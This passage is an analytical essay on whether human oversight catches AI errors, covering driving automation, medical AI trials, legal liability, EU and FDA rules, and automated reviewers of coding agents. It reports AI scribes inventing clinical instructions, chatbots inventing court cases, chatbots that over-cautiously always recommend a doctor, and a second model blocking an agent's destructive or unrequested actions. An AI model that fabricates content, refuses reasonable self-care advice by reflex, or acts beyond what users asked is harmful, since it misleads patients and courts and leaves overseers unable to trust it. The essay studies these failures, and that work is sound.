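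The formula for residual harm assumes that a supervisor can only prevent harm, but someone who can correct the machine can also override it when it is right. To find out how much safety supervision adds, investigators would have to count the crashes that drivers cause by intervening as well as those they prevent.

Engineers can limit the harm from a driver's bad intervention. The NTSB describes speed assistance that makes the accelerator harder to press above the speed limit, or prevents the car from exceeding the limit. The stricter version could have kept the car in Katy far below 70 mph if it had the correct limit for the street. It would also stop a driver who had a good reason to exceed the limit, so the designer has to decide in advance when the car should overrule the driver.

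## Medical AI with and without a qualified reviewer

Unlike the driver of a partly automated car, a doctor who reviews an AI model's advice has years of training in the task and usually has minutes rather than seconds to respond. Medicine is therefore a favourable test of human review, at least where a doctor is available.

### What wrong advice does to doctors

A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

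Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

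No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Errors in the AI's advice were also very common, occurring in half of the cases. If doctors are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, as radiologists are with cancers, they may catch a smaller share in ordinary practice than in the trial.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it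 was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

### Telling doctors which answers to doubt

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for automation bias with 72 physicians with AI training. Everyone diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the output of three AI models from different families.

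Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. Because both groups received flawed advice, the result doesn't show how much of the damage from that advice the cues offset.

The trial tested the two cues together, but the colours probably mattered more. A general accuracy figure is the same for every recommendation, so it can't help a doctor identify which one is wrong. The colours can, provided that the three models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Researchers inserted the errors in this trial on purpose, which may have made them easier for the other models to detect than errors a model makes by itself. If all the models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light next to a wrong answer, which could be worse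 than seeing no light.

### Notes and messages that doctors sign

Most doctors are more likely to encounter AI in their paperwork than in a difficult diagnosis. An AI scribe listens to the doctor and patient talk and drafts a note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to correct the note before signing it. Other software drafts replies to messages patients send through a clinic's website. The doctor sees the draft with the patient's message and can edit the draft or write a new reply.

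*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. The 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They found that 18% of the rated notes left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. Most errors were minor, but 19 notes (5.3%) had one that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. If the rated notes were typical, the scribe produced about 400 notes with errors this serious during the pilot.

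The true number could be higher, because the physicians could only report the errors they noticed. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, a test of two commercial scribes, found errors in 31 of 44 drafts. About 70% of the errors were omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, explains that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

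Physicians in the Davis pilot signed 14.9% of the notes without changing a word. They had no complaint about 68% of the notes they rated, so even a careful reader would have left many notes alone. Some physicians changed an average of 2% of the words and others 69%, probably because they differed in writing style as well as in care.

Doctors do correct matters of substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the edits to 200 notes at another Californian hospital. Of the edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 27% involved medication, and fewer than 10% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. One draft recorded the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump", which the clinician changed to 500 mg.

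Some evidence also suggests that review removes most serious errors. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But ordinary speech recognition only transcribes, and its mistakes often produce noticeably odd words. An AI scribe chooses what to include and writes fluent sentences, so its mistakes are harder to notice. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) concludes that the published evidence on AI scribes does not show whether reviewers are competent at checking the notes or whether they check them at all.

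Raka and colleagues are most concerned about doctors in training. In a study across five American academic health centres, AI scribes saved clinicians an average of 13 minutes of electronic record work per eight hours of scheduled time, but saved trainees 94 minutes. Trainees therefore have the most to gain from relying on a scribe, though they have the least experience for checking its work. Writing notes is also one of the ways they learn to reason about a patient.

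### Do doctors catch errors in draft messages?

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% sent the flawed draft unedited, and only one physician corrected all four.

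In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed AI-generated drafts on average, yet 90% said afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy. In the most dangerous case, a draft gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five physicians caught the error.

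The sample was small, and mistakes could not hurt anyone. The physicians also didn't answer comparable messages without AI, and some might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. Even so, these were practising doctors doing a familiar task, and they caught only a third of the errors.

Doctors seem to be much choosier in real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in live pilots initially used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4%, at a large health system in New York.

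Much of the safety of AI tools that draft replies to patients may come from doctors ignoring the drafts. Hu and colleagues cite a study of hypothetical messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors used every draft and missed the problem in two thirds of the dangerous ones, nearly 5% of replies would carry that risk. At present, doctors presumably reject many of the worst drafts along with the unhelpful ones. As the drafts improve, doctors will use more of them and have less reason to read each one closely.

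The gains so far are modest. One pilot found no change in the time clinicians spent on messages, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, clinicians spent longer reading and wrote longer replies. The underlying problem, as described in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), is that heavy editing defeats the purpose of the draft, while sending it unedited can pass on its errors. Developers can avoid both only by producing drafts that need little correction.

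### Doctors' own skill after they get used to AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether regular use of AI weakens doctors' own skill at colonoscopy, a camera inspection of the bowel. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Four centres in Poland began routinely using an AI system that highlights possible growths. Researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after this change. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. The association with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

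The study was not randomized, so another change at the same time, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain the drop. It covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, all using one AI system, according to the news site The Decoder. The doctors were highly experienced, and the effect on beginners could be larger or smaller.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors had not necessarily lost their skill. They may have become used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma poses the same risk to the patient in either case.

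A media release on Scimex reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI switched on. This is lower than their rate before they started using AI, although the patients may have differed. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI. If doctors in those trials were already used to AI, they may have done unusually badly in the examinations without it.

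### Patients who consult a chatbot at home

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom has no doctor to check the answer. The patient also has to supply the information, without knowing which details matter.

In an Oxford-led trial, Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the condition and decide what to do, for example call an ambulance or see their family doctor. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the results:

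| | AI models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

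The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is a reason not to judge a medical chatbot by its exam results. The trial's implications for safety are less clear. The chatbots didn't improve people's decisions, but the control group also did badly. Even working alone, the models chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time, so patients who gave perfect descriptions and followed the advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice.

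The three models are now several generations old, and tests of newer ones have found errors in both directions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* describes a study in which it advised staying home in more than half of the scenarios that called for emergency care. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* adds that it was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned friends or family who did. Patients often do this, and doctors learn to allow for it.

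Researchers in Germany found the opposite error. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that most of the models they tested always recommended a medical evaluation, and only a few, including GPT-5, ever suggested that people could treat themselves. Excessive caution is safer for an individual with a good clinic nearby, but it sends healthy people to clinics that may already be overcrowded. Patients may also start to ignore a chatbot once they learn that it always recommends a doctor.

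These newer tests used written scenarios, so they measure how well a model responds to a complete description, but not whether newer models are better at getting that description from a worried patient. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) identifies difficulty getting this information as the main weakness, and recommends that chatbots ask for details that patients don't realise are relevant. A chatbot that asked good questions would depend less on the patient's knowledge, but researchers would have to test it with members of the public, as Bean and colleagues did.

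### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and an AI program called AI Consult checks their notes. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors, and who often have no senior colleague to consult.

The program sends the notes to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. The response is green, yellow or red. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

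Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a typical success in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She was treating a four-month-old boy for what seemed to be a cold when she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are rarely wrong.

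Reversing the roles changes what happens when either side fails:

| | AI drafts, clinician checks | Clinician decides, AI checks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI overlooks a problem | The patient depends on the clinician to notice | The patient gets the care the clinician would have given anyway |
| The AI gives wrong advice | The clinician has to correct it | The clinician has to reject it |
| The clinician ignores the AI's output | An error in the draft can reach the patient | A useful warning goes to waste |

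An inattentive clinician therefore loses the benefit of AI Consult but doesn't automatically pass on its mistakes. In this respect the tool is like emergency braking, which backs up the driver, rather than partial automation, which the driver must supervise. The advantage lasts only while clinicians work as carefully as they did before they had the tool. If they start to rely on the green tick instead of their own judgment, they will miss the problems that the AI overlooks.

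For this arrangement to work, the clinician has to examine the patient and record the findings, because the AI sees only the notes. Warnings also have to arrive in time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) explains that Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and was reluctant to take it back. Red warnings also have to be rare enough that clinicians keep reading them, so Penda stopped issuing them for most gaps in a patient's history.

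### What the Penda studies found

Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

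Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red response fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The opposite happened in the Polish colonoscopy centres, perhaps because the Kenyan clinicians had to record their own judgments before the AI responded. Some of the improvement could also come from clinicians learning to write notes that avoid red responses.

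In a later randomized trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days (including death and unresolved symptoms), occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). Since the direction of the difference depends on the adjustment, the trial provides little evidence that patients recovered more often with AI, though it does make a large benefit unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful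 difference would take about 139,000 patients because treatment failures are so rare in primary care.

The documented quality of care improved. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and disregarded 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28% of cases.

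The Nairobi clinicians' main mistake was probably relying on the AI too little, whereas the physicians in Pakistan relied on it too much. Some clinicians in Nairobi may have had practical reasons that didn't appear in the records, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Even so, they apparently failed to act on many good warnings.

The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, although Agweyu and colleagues caution that it was too small to rule out rare harms. Penda's clinics are private, urban and better organised than many others, with regular audits of clinicians' work. In a weaker clinic, the AI would have more errors to catch, but the notes it checks might be less accurate and the clinic might be less able to act on its warnings.

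### When the alternative is no care

Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Requiring a doctor to review all AI advice would keep the tools from many of the people who need help most. Those who want to deploy the tools argue that they should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. An AI tool that is clearly worse than a doctor could still save lives. AI Consult's model also cost only four cents per patient.

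Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Penda trial, told Michigan Public that AI may have its biggest impact on access to care. He suggested that AI could draft notes to give clinicians time for more patients, or even deal with patients itself. The second option goes much further than anything Penda tested, because it removes the person who examines the patient and makes the decision.

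The argument is right to compare the chatbot with the alternative, but calling that alternative "no care" is often inaccurate. Suppose 100 people in a remote district have an illness that needs treatment. A chatbot tells 60 of them to travel to the hospital and wrongly reassures the other 40. If none of the 100 would have gone otherwise, the chatbot helps up to 60 people and leaves the rest no worse off. But if 70 would eventually have gone, and the chatbot persuades the 40 to stay at home, at most 60 get treatment instead of 70. In the British trial, the control group had search engines and common sense, and the people using chatbots did no better.

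According to Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so access may also not be the main problem. Better decisions by existing clinicians would help these patients more than another source of advice, which favours tools like AI Consult over chatbots that work alone.

Critics reply that an AI's errors would affect the people least able to catch them. A patient with no doctor can't get a second opinion, may not recognise that the advice is failing, and has nowhere to go when it does. Errors may also be more frequent, because developers train these models mostly on data from rich countries, where diseases, drugs and record-keeping differ. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned in the same Michigan Public report that "even AI that's approved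 can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active."

This is a serious objection, but refusing to deploy the tools harms the same people. It would be unfair to give them a tool on weaker evidence than richer patients would accept, and to justify this by their lack of alternatives. A lack of doctors lowers the standard a tool has to beat, but the tool must still be shown to beat it.

Such evidence doesn't require 139,000 patients. Bean and colleagues learned a good deal from 1,298 people because they measured whether participants made the right decision rather than whether patients recovered. Researchers could run a similar trial in the local language in a district without doctors, comparing people who use the chatbot with people who do what they normally would.

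## Who is responsible when the expected supervision does not happen

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If a user doesn't check and someone is harmed, OpenAI can cite the notice and argue that the user was at fault. Passi and Singh think OpenAI's promise that users of ChatGPT agent were "always in control" works the same way, because it reassures users but also presents them as responsible for preventing harm.

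The developer's notice to check output gives users true and useful information. It also makes checking part of the tool's intended use, so anyone who relies on unchecked output goes against the developer's advice. Whether the law holds them responsible depends largely on whether it was reasonable to expect them to check and whether the developer could have made the tool safer.

Courts accept this shift most readily when the user is a professional who already had a duty to check. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) explains that American lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of whatever they file, even if a chatbot wrote it. Courts accept the shift less readily when a manufacturer could foresee that people would ignore its warning. In much of American product-liability law, a manufacturer can't escape liability just by warning about a danger that a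 reasonable design change would have removed. A warning also doesn't protect bystanders, who never saw it.

### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

In April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's partial driving automation. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

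In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main criticisms of the car's design, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. The court ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

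The jury treated the driver's inattention and the car's design as joint causes, which is sensible for a tool that depends on supervision. McGee was badly at fault, but attention monitoring is supposed to guard against drivers looking away, so his lapse could not fully excuse the car's poor monitoring.

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the car was not defective, that its warnings were extensive and that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The company has also said that his foot on the accelerator overrode the automatic cruise control. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, as Curley (2026) reports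 in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

The design of Autopilot mattered less if McGee would have reached for his phone even in a car that was not steering itself. The plaintiffs say he was misled about how safe Autopilot was, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Nobody can rerun the journey in an ordinary car, so the percentages are the jury's judgement rather than a measurement.

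The result would probably have been different if McGee had been the only person hurt. As Marquette University Law School notes, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Liability therefore gives manufacturers a stronger reason to protect bystanders than inattentive drivers.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict could stifle new products, Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such verdicts encourage companies to build safer products. Carmakers can now reduce their liability by fitting much better attention monitoring than the minimum, which is cheaper than withdrawing the product. This makes the business groups' worry less serious.

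### What the EU AI Act will require

A lawsuit assigns responsibility after someone has been hurt, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties in advance. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The duties most relevant to supervision cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

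Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They therefore cannot use a warning in place of a feasible design improvement.

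Skipping a review seems to fit the definition of misuse, at least if the provider's instructions require the review, although courts may decide otherwise. A provider whose own records show people approving nearly everything would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen careless approval.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, but this will do little by itself, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not remove the bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

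Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it presents a serious risk. These duties cover much of Passi and Singh's four conditions. But Article 26 does not mention time for oversight, so a regulator could require enough time for each case only by treating it as part of the "necessary support".

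Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight is effective without offering evidence, and that standards bodies have to work out what meaningful oversight is. Article 14 could still be useful if those bodies require providers to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If they accept a stop button and a page of instructions, providers could comply without making anyone safer.

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It did not postpone the duties that already applied, as Steptoe (2026) notes. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

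| Part of the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Since February 2025, with two additions since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | Since August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system | Generally since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 9, 14 and 26 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
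| Articles 9, 14 and 26 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the three articles will not apply to many of the tools that people fail to supervise. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files, and the Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-safety rules.

### The American test for advice to clinicians

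The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The clinician's review is therefore part of the legal reason the FDA does not regulate this software.

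The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how developers can meet this condition. They should state in plain language who the intended users and patients are, what information the software needs, and what evidence supports it. The software should also alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The guidance is not binding, and developers can use another method if it also makes independent review possible.

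Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias grows when people have to act quickly. It does not intend to enforce its device rules for certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours. Covington (2026) points out that the agency has still not explained where "time-critical" begins.

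If a product fails the test, the FDA can oversee it as a device, so someone other than the clinician may have to examine its safety, but the product is not banned. Software that advises patients directly cannot use the exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

The FDA's approach takes account of the time and information doctors have, which is better than assuming that any doctor can check any advice. But it covers only whether clinicians can review the advice, and those who can may still miss its errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could review it, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The FDA says that developers may need usability tests in some cases. Planting errors in those tests would show whether clinicians review the advice independently, as well as whether they can.

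### Blame without control, and approval without evidence

A rule that puts a person in charge of a machine can also expose that person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room indicator suggested it had closed. The operators made mistakes and received much of the blame, though the design had misled them. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable information, and they stalled the plane.

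Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. McGee could have prevented the crash by leaving his phone on the floor. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day, and whom the organisation would punish for slowing the work, has far less control. Before blaming the person, an investigator should ask what they could have noticed and done at the time, and who set the limits on their time and information.

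In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight that such policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let an algorithm decide who gets a benefit may adopt the algorithm because an official has the final say. If the official rarely disagrees, the agency has in effect automated the decision, and both agency and vendor can blame the official when it goes wrong.

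He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and decide whether to approve it. This moves the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution that wants the tool.

One difficulty is that agencies rarely have to prove that their existing decisions are good. If officials working alone make many mistakes, a long approval process could delay an improvement. That risk is a reason to compare the tool and its reviewer with the present system before adopting the tool. Green's demand is modest, since an agency can plant errors in a trial and count how many its officials catch before the public depends on their review.

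### The case for keeping a named person

A named human reviewer can be valuable even if they miss many errors, because they have to give reasons and can face consequences. If nobody is answerable for a decision, an organisation can blame the software, the software company can blame the organisation's data, and the person affected gets no explanation.

People can also appeal to that person. EU data-protection law, for example, lets people ask for human intervention and contest certain important decisions that a computer makes alone. An appeal can work better than routine review because the person affected can often point out what is wrong, so the reviewer does not have to find a rare error unaided. Manheim and Homewood list appeals and liability among the ways to correct errors afterwards. But appeals cannot undo every harm, and they don't help people who don't know that a decision was wrong.

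Instead of blaming whoever clicked "approve", the organisation can name a manager who answers for the whole arrangement, including how many cases each reviewer handles. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and secure access to the records needed to investigate failures. Unlike most individual reviewers, a manager with a budget can act on those recommendations.

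The remaining argument for naming a person as responsible is that people take more care when they will suffer for their mistakes. Lawyers are a good test of this because they have the skill to check a legal citation, usually have time before a deadline, and know that a court can punish them if they don't check it.

### Whether liability makes people check

AI models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and references. In 2023, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case was widely publicised, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI. Over 800 of those decisions involved licensed lawyers. The figures come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business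 school HEC Paris.

The legal-data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted the database's American entries involving lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner at a large Illinois firm who used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She had published an article about the dangers of unverified AI, and her firm's policy required lawyers to check AI output carefully. She said she knew that other partners would review her work. They did, but none of the brief's several reviewers caught an invented case. The lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases to be part of his final review.

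The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that a New York lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He filed more false citations after the court had challenged him, and the judge entered judgment against his client, who thus bore the consequences of the lawyer's failure to check.

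These cases show that liability does not reliably make people check, even when they can easily look up whether a case exists on a free website. The count cannot show how often liability fails, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, checked the result and filed a correct brief, or how many invented citations there would have been without the threat of punishment.

More lawyers are using AI, and judges and opponents now know what to look for, so the rise in cases does not prove that lawyers are becoming more careless. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions, and is not meant to cover every false citation. Many entries record only a warning.

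The larger number of cases involving people without lawyers also does not show that professional duties work. In the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the confirmed or suspected cases involved people or companies representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. But Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often. That would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group had filed.

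The count also includes only errors that courts notice, and an invented case is unusually easy to expose. As Hicks points out, an AI-written brief can also cite a real case for a claim the case does not support, or concede an argument that the client needed. A judge may never notice such errors, so the threat of a fine gives lawyers little reason to look for them.

The penalties may be too small and uncertain to change routine behaviour. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If a lawyer thinks that one AI-assisted brief in 100 contains an invented case and that the court will spot it half the time, the expected fine is $15 a brief, much less than an hour of the lawyer's time is worth. Damage to a career can be far worse than a fine, but it is just as easy to dismiss when the tool has been right for months. A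 more accurate tool lowers the expected penalty further, which weakens the reason to check.

Pay combined with immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers. Lawyers rarely get such feedback because a court may take weeks to discover a false citation, or may never discover it.

Liability may work better when it falls on people who can change how the work is done. The Illinois court fined the drafting lawyer $10,000 and her firm $50,000. A fine may make a lawyer resolve to be more careful, but she may forget by the next deadline. Her firm can require one person to open every cited case before it files a brief.

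## Automated reviewers in place of people

If people skip checks even when a court can fine them, a developer can assign the checking to software. An automated reviewer is a second AI model that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. It can run at any hour and isn't affected by boredom. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that its reviewer blocked dangerous commands as often late in a session as early on, while the testers got worse at blocking them.

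Anthropic calls its version auto mode. The company released a preview for Claude Code in March 2026, when its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using the feature in isolated environments. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on several individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, if the software is up to date.

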